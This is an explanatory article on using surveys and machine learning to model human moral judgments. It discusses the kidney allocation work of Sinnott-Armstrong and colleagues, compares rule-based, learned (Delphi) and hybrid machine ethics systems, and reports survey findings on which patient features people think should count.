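# Teaching AI to Predict Human Moral Judgments from Surveys: Choosing Features, Constructing Conflicts and Testing the Model

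## What the method is, and the kidney problem it was built for

Since about 2016, computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists have been developing a way to model human moral judgment on a computer, so as to predict what a person or group would judge to be right in a new case. They ask people which features of a situation ought to count in a moral decision, write short cases in which those features conflict, and ask people to decide the cases. They then use machine learning to look for a rule that reproduces the answers, and test the rule on answers that were not used to find it. Much of the work concerns who should receive a donated kidney when several patients need it.

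In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) recount a transplant surgeon's story about a call that woke him at 3 a.m. A kidney donor had died in a car crash, and he had to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He had only a few minutes because the kidney was deteriorating, the staff had to prepare the patient for surgery, and he had to leave for the hospital himself. He was groggy and had no time to read the charts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that he presumably also liked some of his patients more than others.

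Suppose this surgeon had already decided several hundred invented cases of the same kind while rested and in no hurry, and a program had learned from them how he weighs factors such as a patient's age against the urgency of the need. He could compare his half-awake choice with the program's prediction. If the two agreed, he would have some reason to be more confident. If they disagreed, he would have a reason to think again, or to call someone on the hospital's ethics committee if there was time. The comparison helps only if the program predicts what he would decide when rested, since he already knows what he would choose at 3 a.m.

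In the United States, a surgeon would not normally have this much freedom to choose. A national automated system lists possible recipients at several hospitals in order of priority, as ABC News explains in *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). The team that receives an offer must quickly decide whether the organ suits that patient, and if it declines, the offer moves to the next candidate. Lentine, Smith and colleagues report in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, the yearly statistics of the US transplant system, that priority for kidneys from deceased donors depends mainly on how long a patient's kidneys have been failing. Some discretion remains, since the same report names allocation out of sequence as a growing concern. But much of the moral choice happens earlier, when somebody writes the ranking rules, so a model of people's judgments could inform those rules as well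 as a surgeon's decision.

### Why someone has to set priorities

A person whose kidneys have failed can live on dialysis, in which a machine usually filters the blood, but a transplant offers the best chance of long survival to patients fit enough to have one. There are far too few kidneys. On 30 July 2026, 95,492 people in the United States were waiting for one, while US hospitals performed 27,574 kidney transplants in all of 2025. People join the list as fast as others leave it. Lentine and colleagues report that in 2024 hospitals added 49,249 adults and removed 3,743 who had died and 4,901 who had become too sick for the operation.

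Most transplanted kidneys come from people who have died. Since most people have two kidneys and need only one, a relative, a spouse or (rarely) a stranger can also donate one while alive. Kidneys from living donors tend to last longer. Among recipients aged 65 or over, 79.8 per cent of those with a living donor's kidney were alive with a working transplant five years later, compared with 66.1 per cent of those with a deceased donor's.

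A person willing to donate a kidney may be incompatible with the patient they want to help. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg imagine two such pairs. A wife with type A blood needs a kidney, but her husband has type B and cannot donate to her. A brother with type B blood also needs one, but his sister has type A. The sister can donate to the wife and the husband to the brother, so both patients get a kidney. This arrangement is called kidney exchange. It accounted for 23.4 per cent of the 6,419 living-donor transplants in the United States in 2024, or about 1,500 operations.

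A swap among four people is easy to find, but finding the best swaps among hundreds is a hard computing problem. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) represents the problem as a network. Each point is a patient with an incompatible donor, and an arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor is compatible with the second pair's patient. A closed loop of arrows is a possible round of swaps. Surgeons must perform all the operations in a loop at the same time so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney, which is why exchanges usually limit loops to two, three or four pairs. A donor who wants nothing in return can start an open chain instead. Software searches for the combination of loops and chains with the highest total score.

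Moral judgments enter the method through the score. Freedman and colleagues give an example with three pairs. In one, a type-A patient has a type-B donor; in each of the other two, a type-B patient has a type-A donor. Only one swap can take place, so one of the two type-B patients goes without a kidney. If nobody has decided which of them should come first, the choice depends on the inner workings of the software. In practice, committees set priorities by attaching numerical weights to possible transplants. The US weights have reflected factors as different as which hospital registered the pair and whether the patient once donated an organ. Freedman and colleagues call the way committees set these weights ad hoc and often opaque, and the hybrid method offers another way to set them.

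### The seven steps

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg distinguish three approaches, following Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*. In a top-down approach, programmers supply general moral principles and the machine applies them to cases. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns moral judgment from examples, with no principles or moral categories given in advance. In a hybrid approach, people supply the moral categories and the machine learns from their judgments how much weight to give each one.

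Their hybrid method has seven steps, and they hope it will work in law, war, business and private life as well as medicine. The example here follows a nurse answering a kidney survey. Both the example and its numbers are invented.

1. Researchers ask ordinary people or experts to describe moral problems in the area. The nurse writes about one kidney and two patients, a young man who drank heavily and an older woman who never drank.
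2. They ask which features are morally relevant. The nurse answers "how young they are" and "whether they brought it on themselves". Other people write "age" and "alcohol".
3. They edit the answers for clarity, redundancy and completeness. The two remarks about youth and age become one feature, age in years. The remark about bringing it on themselves is vague, and becomes the number of drinks a day before diagnosis.
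4. They construct scenarios in which the edited features conflict. Patient A is 30 and had five drinks a day, while patient B is 70 and did not drink. Age favours A and drinking favours B.
5. They ask which act is wrong in each conflict or, in the kidney case, who should get the organ. The nurse chooses A. In another conflict the drinker is 50 and the abstainer 60, and this time she chooses the abstainer.
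6. They extract a model of the individual. Suppose that each year of youth earns a patient one point and each daily drink costs five. Patient A then beats B by 40 points to 25, and the 60-year-old abstainer beats the drinker by 25 to 10, just as the nurse decided.
7. They apply the model to new scenarios and improve it. A 40-year-old who had three drinks a day is up against a 60-year-old who had none. The model predicts the younger patient, by 20 to 15, but the nurse picks the older one. If each drink costs seven points instead of five, the model gets this case right, by 21 to 20, and still fits her first two answers. Another new case can now test the revised model.

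Three answers are far too few, because many different rules would fit them. In an interview with the journalist Richard Sergay, Sinnott-Armstrong spoke of 30 to 50 choices per person to train a model and ten new ones to test it. He and Skorburg also doubt that moral considerations simply add up like points. For instance, having five dependent children may count in a patient's favour unless the patient has been convicted of child abuse.

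The kidney project departs slightly from the list. It starts at step two, because the moral problem was already clear, and after the editing it adds a check in which new respondents say whether they accept the revised features and whether anything is missing. The authors also want to correct the finished models for ignorance, confusion and partiality, to bring them closer to an imagined judge who is informed, rational and impartial. The authors call the whole procedure "artificial improved democracy".

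### Describing, advising and deciding

A model of the nurse could serve three purposes, which are easily confused. The most modest is to describe how she, or people like her, would judge and which features drive the judgment. Accurate predictions are enough for this purpose, even if the judgments being predicted are bigoted.

A model that advises someone who still makes the decision has to do more, because its advice is useful only if it is sometimes right when the person is wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong gave Sergay the example of a hospital committee with ten cases and one hour. The members write down a provisional answer for each case, and a computer compares these with the answers it predicts from the committee's past decisions. If the answers differ on two cases, the committee spends its hour on those two. The members may conclude that the computer is wrong, in which case they enter their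 verdict and the model learns from it, or they may find that they had overlooked something or been swayed by dislike of the patient. This seems a sensible use of the hour, but it leaves the other eight cases with hardly any discussion, and because the model learned from the committee, both could be making the same mistake in any of them.

Predictions can also be used to decide in people's place. Freedman and colleagues come close to this. They turned survey answers into a score for each type of patient and built the scores into kidney exchange software, which uses them to break ties between solutions that give the same, maximum number of transplants. In those ties, the software uses the scores to select patients without a doctor weighing the prediction against their own view. The researchers ran this only in simulation, however, and they do not recommend their scores for a real exchange,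 which in their view would need expert advice and the involvement of patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim to describe and to advise. They write that the doctor "still has to decide", and they would not hand the decision over completely in the foreseeable future. They treat the machine's corrected predictions as evidence about what is truly right or wrong rather than a final answer, and admit that the evidence could mislead. Other statements by Sinnott-Armstrong and his colleagues go well beyond advice. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, sought a general framework that an AI agent could use to make moral decisions itself, with self-driving cars among their examples. And when Sergay brought up HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew,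 Sinnott-Armstrong replied that if a man were acting for his own good and against everybody else's, maybe we would want the machine to stop him.

### Where the programme came from

*AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* (Kumar, 2016) describes a project at Duke University called "How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence", for which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, listed a grant of $200,000. The applicants argued that most AI systems of the time chose actions by their consequences alone, whereas people also care about rights, roles, promises and motives. From the start, they hoped to build machines that could make moral judgments and act on them, and to help people catch their own mistakes by comparing their judgments with the machine's. An early trial applied techniques from recommender systems, such as software that suggests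 films, to an existing set of moral ratings on a five-point scale. The best version predicted 55 per cent of the ratings correctly, which the team compared with the 20 per cent expected from random guessing. That baseline is low, because a program that always chose the most common rating would score above 20 per cent unless all five ratings were equally common.

The 2017 paper by Conitzer and colleagues turned the idea into a research proposal with two possible approaches. One was to extend game theory, the mathematics of decisions among several parties, to account for things like betrayal. The other was to describe moral dilemmas by their key features, have people label the right choice, and train a program on the labels. The authors preferred a list of features to a description in ordinary words partly because the software of the time could not handle such descriptions. Language models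 now read them easily, so that reason no longer applies. The authors also argued that a moral agent should be able to explain why its action is right, which is easier with a model built on recognisable features, and this reason has held up better.

In 2017 the plan was to take the features from the literature of moral philosophy and psychology. For their kidney study, Freedman and colleagues instead asked members of the public for features, in surveys run between autumn 2016 and summer 2017. They present this study as a working example of a hybrid. Kidney matching suited the method, which its developers say works best in a narrow domain where it is clear which features matter, and software was already matching patients to donors. Progress was still slow. Sinnott-Armstrong told Sergay that at a computer science conference the team tried to predict visitors' choices and did better than chance,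 "but not as well as we would have hoped".

The neuroscientist Schaich Borg, the philosopher Sinnott-Armstrong and the computer scientist Conitzer explain the method to general readers in *Moral AI* (2024). According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Getting to Moral AI*, the book explains how to combine the top-down and bottom-up approaches, and its worked example is again kidney allocation.

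## Choosing between written rules, learning from examples and a hybrid

Anyone building a machine to give moral verdicts must first decide where its standards will come from. Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach set out the top-down, bottom-up and hybrid options in a 2005 article.

The nurse's first case can test all of them. There is one kidney for two patients. Patient A is 30 and had five drinks a day before diagnosis, while Patient B is 70 and did not drink.

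### Writing the rules down

The most famous rules for machines are Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. If two patients need the same kidney, one will come to harm whatever the robot does, so the first law rules out both choices without ranking them. The second law leaves the choice to whoever gives the orders. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that orders may also conflict, as when one person sends the robot to the United States and another sends it to the United Kingdom.

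Consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, ranks the choices. But applying it by machine requires specifying what counts as a good consequence, for whom, over what period and with what probability. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a simple consequentialist program called Jeremy. For each action, the user estimates how pleasant the result will be for each person affected, from −2 to 2, and how likely that result is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplies each person's two numbers, adds up the products for each action and recommends the action with the highest total.

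Suppose the user enters 2 for getting the kidney and −2 for missing out. Missing out is very likely to be bad for either patient (0.8). The transplant is very likely to go well for A (0.8) and somewhat likely to go well for B (0.5). Giving A the kidney then scores 1.6 − 1.6 = 0, and giving it to B scores 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6, so A gets it. The user's estimates determine this result. The scale stops at 2 whether a patient gains five years or forty, and A's drinking counts only if it makes the transplant less likely to succeed.

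A full consequentialist calculation would cover everyone affected in the long run. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg doubt that anyone could obtain the information or that a computer could process it in time. A programmer who considers only some people, or only the next few years, has to justify the cut-off. Anderson and colleagues abandoned consequentialism because it could permit killing one person to save five, a serious defect in a system that allocates organs. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, defend a milder version that accepts any option with good enough results. That version would help little here, since a transplant for either patient might be good enough.

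The philosopher W. D. Ross proposed seven duties instead of one principle: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and self-improvement. Each is "prima facie", meaning that it binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Such duties are closer to how most people think than an absolute rule such as "never lie", which is easy to program but forbids lying even to save a friend from an assassin. In the kidney case, beneficence favours A, who has more years to gain. Justice, which Anderson and colleagues describe as treating people as they deserve in light of their past behaviour and their rights, may favour B. Ross advises resolving such conflicts by intuition, which a machine lacks.

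Medical ethics has a shorter list, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. If both patients want the transplant, respect for autonomy gives no reason to choose one over the other. Justice could mean giving priority to the sicker patient, to the one who has waited longer, or to the one who did not contribute to their own illness. A programmer has to pick one of these meanings and then decide how much extra benefit outweighs it. The four principles don't settle either choice, so they leave most of the moral decision to the programmer.

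Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the worst problem is choosing which principles to program in the first place, because moral theorists disagree and nobody has a neutral way to choose between their theories. Some philosophers doubt that any list of principles would be adequate. Jonathan Dancy, for example, argues that no general principle can capture all the ways morally relevant factors affect one another.

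Defenders of written rules can fairly reply that a hospital does not have to derive its policy from a moral theory. People with very different theories can accept a rule that favours the patient whose kidneys failed first, as the US ranking mostly does. A patient can read such a rule, work out where it ranks her and argue that it is unfair, and a regulator can check whether the software follows it. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that ethics depends on open debate, which requires transparency about the norms in force and a right to contest them. They would rather build in safeguards, like seat belts in cars, than have machines reason morally. They are criticising machine learning, but their argument also supports written rules. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* takes another point in favour of rules from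 Wallach and Allen: a system that learns only from examples gives no assurance that it will follow an important principle, even where the principle plainly applies.

This answers the objection about theories better than the one about weights. Anyone can read a policy that gives a child 100 points and a former donor 50, but it may still be impossible to find out why the points are not the other way round. People who write rules still need evidence about how much each factor should count, and judgments about particular cases are one source of it.

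### Learning from examples

The philosopher Marcello Guarini tried this approach early on. He trained small neural networks, programs that adjust many numerical connections until their output fits a set of examples, to classify moral cases. Dancy had suggested that such networks could help explain how people sort cases without relying on principles. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini used his networks to cast doubt on this. Elsewhere he used "contributory standards", considerations that count for or against an act without settling the question, to describe how a trained network grouped its cases. If he is right, learning from examples and weighing a list of features may be more similar than they look.

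Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg sketch a much larger version. Perhaps 1,000 people describe moral problems in their own words and say which act is wrong, and each then judges perhaps 100 problems that others wrote. A program is trained on 90 per cent of the cases and tested on how well it predicts the rest. The nurse might write about "a lad who drank like a fish" and "a retired lady who never touched a drop", and the program would have to learn from the cases that youth and drinking matter.

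They raised two objections to this approach in 2021. First, it needs a lot of data, because a program that doesn't know which categories matter has to consider every word, even "a" and "the". Second, it is opaque. The program might predict that the nurse will choose the boy, but it would not give a reason she would recognise as one, and a patient passed over for a kidney deserves a reason.

A test of both came in October 2021, when the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, put a program called Delphi online. A user typed in an act, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi returned a short verdict, in this case "it's bad". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, who describe the program in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), started from a Google language model already trained on a large body of text and then on common-sense questions. They trained it further on the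 Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments.

About 1.5 million of these come from Social Chemistry, a dataset of rules of thumb for everyday life, and the rest come from three smaller datasets. The total overstates how many opinions people gave, because software produced some entries by turning a rule into its opposite and reversing the answer. As Talat and colleagues point out, much of the material came from Reddit, especially a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Paid online workers supplied the judgments. Those whose backgrounds the datasets record were overwhelmingly white and American.

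Delphi's best-known score is 92.8 per cent. The researchers measured it by asking three online workers to vote on whether each of Delphi's verdicts was plausible, using 1,000 cases from outside the training data. This is an easier test than predicting which patient a particular nurse will choose, because two different verdicts on the same act can both be plausible. GPT-3, a general language model of the time, scored 60.2 per cent without examples and 82.8 per cent with some. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, added GPT-4, which scored 79.5 per cent without examples. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores don't show how Delphi compares with current models.

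A less noticed result bears on the first objection. With only 0.1 per cent of its training examples, at most about 1,700, Delphi was already right 86.9 per cent of the time. The full set raised this to 93.2 per cent, so a thousand times as many examples cut the errors roughly in half. A pretrained language model has already learned from ordinary text that "lad" implies youth and that "the" rarely matters, so it does not have to learn this from moral judgments. It still needs a lot of data, but most of that data is now text written for other purposes. It is less clear how far this applies to allocating kidneys, because the Norm Bank consists largely of simple, familiar situations, and it is harder to choose between two patients who each have a good claim.

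Delphi also handled changes of context well. Its verdict was "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. The researchers wrote 259 situations with added details like these, and whenever the details changed people's judgment, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction. When the researchers also compared how far the judgments moved, agreement fell to 74.5 per cent.

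The public quickly found flaws in Delphi's judgments. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi labeled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children acceptable but spending $15 billion wasteful. Users easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers from it, and its website had a disclaimer within days. Delphi also had trouble judging illegal acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry. It labeled eating with the left hand in India normal, though many people there find this offensive.

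To measure prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups and checked whether Delphi's answers affirmed that each group has each right. Delphi failed in 1.3 per cent of the 8,094 combinations, but in about 6 per cent of those involving groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. Some of this may reflect the wording, because "poor people have the right to own property" can be read as a description of how things are. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", overall failures dropped to 0.2 per cent, though some remained for homeless people. For a kidney program, the concentration of failures in certain groups is more worrying than the average rate, because if a doctor's description mentions that a patient is homeless, nothing in a design like Delphi's keeps the word from lowering that patient's chances.

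Talat and colleagues think better data would not solve the problem, and call such systems unsafe however accurate they are. Some of their objections are to the task itself. Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is a question of health rather than morality. A short phrase also leaves out most of a situation and can be ambiguous. In "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", the cheeseburger could be the weapon or belong to the victim.

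Jiang and colleagues said that Delphi only describes people's moral views. Talat and colleagues' main reply is that "it's wrong" tells people how to act, whatever its origin, so the program turns a group's average opinion into a norm. Averaging works for guessing the weight of an ox because the ox has a true weight. But in parts of Europe the average view of Roma people is hostile, and that does not make hostility right. An earlier version of the critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), noted that "Judge" was the last of the four stages Delphi's makers had listed for a machine ethics system.

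This seems right about Delphi but too strong as a claim about every model that predicts moral judgments. A pollster who reports that 70 per cent of nurses would choose patient A has not told anybody to choose A. Delphi's output could have been worded as a prediction that most American online workers would object to an act, but it was worded as "it's wrong". Labelling the output as a prediction of people's opinions will not do much good, though, if a hospital carries out whatever the model predicts. Talat and colleagues also ask who would answer for such a decision, since the workers who supplied the judgments do not control how they are used and a program cannot be held to account.

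The 2025 article presents Delphi as a predictor of US participants' judgments. It acknowledges that the people who provided the data were mainly educated and white, and that Delphi is certainly not ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions. But it does not fully answer the second objection from 2021. Researchers can change a description one word at a time and see when Delphi's verdict changes, but this shows only which words affect the verdict, not why they do. Language models can now write out reasons for their answers, but even a well-written reason may not be the one that produced the answer.

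### Dividing the work

Jiang and colleagues tried to fix Delphi by adding rules. One version splits a description into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole, and adds verdicts from ten hand-written principles such as "do not kill". It then selects the overall verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. For example, Delphi's verdict on the "greater good" part of "mass genocide for greater good" is positive, but the other verdicts outweigh it, so the overall verdict is negative. This version did 3.7 per cent better on provocative questions from the public and 2.0 per cent worse on ordinary ones. Users can also trace which verdicts went into the answer.

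"Hybrid" can mean almost any mixture of rules and learning, and other hybrid systems divide the work quite differently. In MedEthEx, which Anderson and colleagues built before 2006, people supply the duties and the program learns when one outweighs another. It deals with a single dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores both actions on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for full satisfaction, and says which action is right.

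The program learns by inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for a logical rule that fits every example. From four cases, MedEthEx learned that one action is better than another if at least one of these conditions holds:

- It scores at least 3 points higher on autonomy.
- It scores at most 1 point lower on avoiding harm, 3 lower on doing good and 1 lower on autonomy.
- It scores at least 1 point higher on avoiding harm and at most 2 lower on autonomy.
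- It scores at least 3 points higher on doing good and at most 2 lower on autonomy.

When a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer, trying again to persuade him scores 1 on avoiding harm, 1 on doing good and −1 on autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores −1, −1 and 1. Trying again is therefore 2 points higher on the first two duties and 2 lower on autonomy, which meets the third condition. When a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs, trying again is 4 points higher on avoiding harm and on doing good, but 3 lower on autonomy because his decision is fully his own. No condition allows autonomy to be 3 points lower, so the health worker should accept his decision. The rule amounts to challenging a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and the patient stands to suffer some harm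 or lose a great deal of benefit.

Anderson and colleagues report that this rule also covers the other 14 cases that the scoring allows. But the dilemma is very small, and the right answers came from a textbook and the team's own ethicist. Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe *GenEth*, a more general successor that does not need a complete list of duties at the start. If an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, the program points out the contradiction, and the ethicist must add a feature that distinguishes the cases or score an existing one more finely. In an example about when a car should take control from its driver, the case of a driver speeding to a hospital leads the ethicist to add two features, the speed limit and imminent harm to people. Ethicists later agreed with GenEth's judgment on 123 of 140 test questions (about 88 per cent).

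Neither system would help much in choosing between patients A and B. MedEthEx leaves out justice, the duty most relevant to that choice. Both systems also learn from cases on which ethicists agree, and people disagree about whether A's drinking should count against him. Anderson and Anderson think that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) notes that this policy means losing whatever advantages the machine had. In the kidney case, someone would still have to choose, possibly the surgeon at 3 a.m.

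*A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* criticises the Andersons for relying on one contested theory and for learning a ranking of duties that may be opaque and prejudiced. The charge of opacity is hard to reconcile with MedEthEx, whose whole rule fits in four lines. The paper instead proposes using machine learning to estimate facts, such as how long each patient would live, and written moral rules to make the decision. The system stores many rules from rival theories and applies each rule only when the information it requires is available or easy to obtain and calculate.

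Good survival forecasts would bring in a rule that maximises years of life, which would give A the kidney. Records of who had waited longer might bring in a rule about fair turns, which could favour B. The paper admits that two rules may conflict and that the rule in force may lead to disaster, but replies that a system built on a single theory runs similar risks. It also predicts that the maximising rule will rarely apply because the calculations are so demanding. That is less reassuring in transplant medicine, which has plenty of survival statistics. Two hospitals with the same patients could also follow different moral theories because they keep different records, even though the difference in records gives them no moral reason to do so.

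In the survey method, the weights given to youth and sobriety come from people's choices, not from a principle. This is why Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that their hybrid might more accurately be called a supervised bottom-up method. By "supervised" they mean that people have specified which categories the program uses. It therefore receives the nurse's case as two ages and two numbers of drinks, without the lad, the retired lady or anything else she wrote. In machine learning, "supervised" normally means that a program trains on examples with the answers attached, and in that sense Delphi is supervised too.

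In 2021, one attraction of this approach was that it needs less data. That is still an advantage, since a few dozen choices from one person are far fewer than 1,700 examples, but pretrained models have made it less important. A better reason now is that a hospital can keep homelessness out of the calculation by leaving it off the list of features, although another feature may still act as a stand-in for it. The drawback is that the model can use only what is on the list. If A stopped drinking two years ago to look after his children and no feature records it, the nurse may change her mind when she learns this, but the model's prediction will stay the same.

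| Approach | What it needs | What it can explain | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | A theory or agreed policy, exact definitions and an order of priority | Which rule decided the case | Vague terms and conflicts stop it, and its weights may be arbitrary |
| Learning from descriptions, as in Delphi | A pretrained language model and thousands of judged cases | Which changes of wording alter the verdict | It picks up prejudices and accidents of wording |
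| Rules learned from ethicists, as in MedEthEx and GenEth | Scores for each duty and verdicts on which ethicists agree | Which condition decided the case and which examples it came from | It has nothing to learn from where ethicists disagree |
| Pluralist hybrid | Rules from several theories and data for forecasts | Which rule applied and with what numbers, but not where the numbers came from | Rules conflict, and the available data determine the theory |
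| Survey method | A list of features and a few dozen choices per person | Which features drove the prediction and by how much | It misses whatever is not on the list and copies people's mistakes |

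## Finding out which features people think should count

A mistake in the list of features affects everything built on it. To make the list, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg ask people both what should and what should not influence who gets a kidney. The features people reject are the ones they themselves regard as bias, so researchers can keep them out of the model.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg plan to survey doctors and hospital administrators as well as the public. They accept that these surveys can show which features people think should count but cannot establish which ones really should.

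### Asking without suggesting answers

Freedman and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants read a short description of the kidney waiting list and imagined a country writing a new policy for it. Each person then listed four features of patients that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Asking an open question limits how much researchers' own ideas influence the answers. It can also reveal features the researchers had missed, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say happened in their surveys.

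Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. According to Freedman's thesis on the same project, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (2017), they disagreed mainly when one used a category that the other didn't yet have, and they settled these differences by discussion. They discarded nonsensical answers and anything the matching software was already assumed to handle, such as medical compatibility. They also dropped every category that people mostly wanted the policy to ignore, which left eight categories.

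| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behaviour, such as diet, exercise, drinking and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health, apart from the kidney disease | 44 | 9 |
| Dependants | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected length and quality of life | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude, including mental readiness for surgery | 6 | 0 |

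Only the first three went into the next survey, because the count dropped sharply after general health, from 44 to 18.

Freedman and colleagues warn that these numbers may be skewed. Their instructions gave age as an example of a feature, which probably raised its count. They chose age because people often named it in informal trials and because kidney policy already took some account of it. People also named only the features that came to mind. The researchers suggest that perhaps 30 people would have said yes if asked directly whether criminal records should count, but that few would think of crime while answering questions about health policy.

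Freedman writes in the thesis that 69 per cent of respondents thought criminal record should be included, but that figure is 9 out of 13 mentions. At least 87 of the 100 participants did not mention criminal records.

### Editing the answers

Editing people's answers into features takes considerable judgment. Freedman and colleagues reduced the health behaviour category, which held remarks about exercise, diet, drink and drugs, to a single feature, how much the patient drank before diagnosis. They chose alcohol because drinking is at least potentially under a person's control and can contribute to kidney disease. Both reasons are sensible, but somebody who wrote "exercise", meaning that patients who look after themselves will do better with a new kidney, now appears to support counting past drinking against people.

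Editors can also add features that nobody mentioned. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would take these from ethicists, and cite the philosopher Bernard Gert, whose book *Common Morality* lists morally relevant features. Gert's features are answers to general questions about an act, such as what harm it would cause or prevent and whether there is a better alternative. Someone has to translate them into facts about patients. The question about harm might become how soon a patient will die without a transplant, and the one about alternatives how well the patient is coping on dialysis.

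Editing the list gives the editors a lot of power over the result, so the kidney project checks the edited list with new participants, several times if necessary. Freedman and colleagues reported no such check; they went straight from the counts to asking people to choose between patients.

For kidneys, the Duke group has a preliminary version of the three lists that should come out at the end:

- **Relevant:** Almost all participants accepted urgency of need, time on the waiting list, likelihood of success, age, current health, and the length and quality of life after a transplant. Most also accepted smoking, alcohol abuse and drug abuse, whether before or after diagnosis.
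- **Irrelevant:** The vast majority rejected race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth and reliance on government assistance.
- **Controversial:** People disagreed about mental health, violent and non-violent crime, and the number of children or elderly people who depend on the patient.

The lists come from a survey by Kenzie Doyle and others in the group. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's paper and *AI Methods in Bioethics* (Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer, 2020) both cite the survey as work in progress. Neither gives percentages, so readers can't tell how far apart "most" and "controversial" are.

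### Asking about each feature by name

Several of the same researchers have published full results for a different shortage, that of ventilators. In *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) asked the UK public who should get a ventilator when there are not enough for everyone with severe COVID-19. In June 2020, 525 people answered open questions much like Freedman's, with five features to name on each side and a space to explain each one. That November and December, a separate group of 505 rated 30 features drawn from the first survey on a scale from −3 (should count strongly against a patient) to 3 (should count strongly in the patient's favour), with 0 meaning no weight.

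| Feature | Named unprompted as something to consider | Answers when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 81% | Being older: 21% against |
| Prospect of recovery | 72% | Low chance of survival: 51% against, 28% in favour |
| Dependants | 36% | 57% in favour |
| Waiting time | 5% | Long wait: 84% in favour |
| Criminal history | 5% | Violent crime: 46% against; serious non-violent crime: 21% against |
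| Pregnancy | 3% | 86% in favour |

Pregnancy shows most clearly the risk of relying on open questions. Hardly anyone mentioned it unprompted, yet when asked about it directly, more people counted it in a patient's favour than almost any other feature. The open answers also followed the same pattern as the kidney answers, with three popular features (age, general health and prospect of recovery) and then a steep drop, from 72 to 36 per cent. Keeping only the features above the drop, as Freedman and colleagues did, would have lost both pregnancy and waiting time. Their cut was reasonable for a demonstration that needed a small number of questions, but it is a poor way to find out what people consider relevant.

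The number of mentions also doesn't show whether a feature should count for or against a patient. Although 81 per cent named age, being older got an average rating of 0.47, slightly in the older patient's favour. And people may repeatedly mention a feature but give it little weight. In *Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation*, a study of UK kidney patients, having children or other dependants was among the lowest-rated factors but came up repeatedly in interviews.

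Direct questions have weaknesses too. Naming a feature encourages people to form an opinion about it, and some opinions in the ventilator survey are hard to believe. A serious non-violent crime got an average rating of −0.03. Since 21 per cent of people counted it against the patient, others must have counted it in the patient's favour to about the same extent. No familiar moral view gives criminals priority for ventilators, so some respondents probably misread the scale or answered carelessly. A fixed list also leaves things out. Chan and colleagues could not ask about vaccination because there was no vaccine when they ran the first survey. In that survey, ten people refused to name any relevant feature, five of them because they thought picking one was unfair or discriminatory, a view they could have expressed on the rating form only by entering 30 zeros.

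Results for one treatment may not hold for another. Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, asked 172 UK adults about 13 factors in allocating livers. Most would give priority to younger patients, but respondents to the ventilator survey, on average, would not. Most also thought past crime was irrelevant, while 76.5 per cent would favour patients who were predicted to drink less in future. The two surveys also differ in their wording and answer options, so the cause of the disagreement over age is uncertain. Still, it would be unwise to take a list of features for allocating kidneys from either survey.

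### Features that stand in for something else

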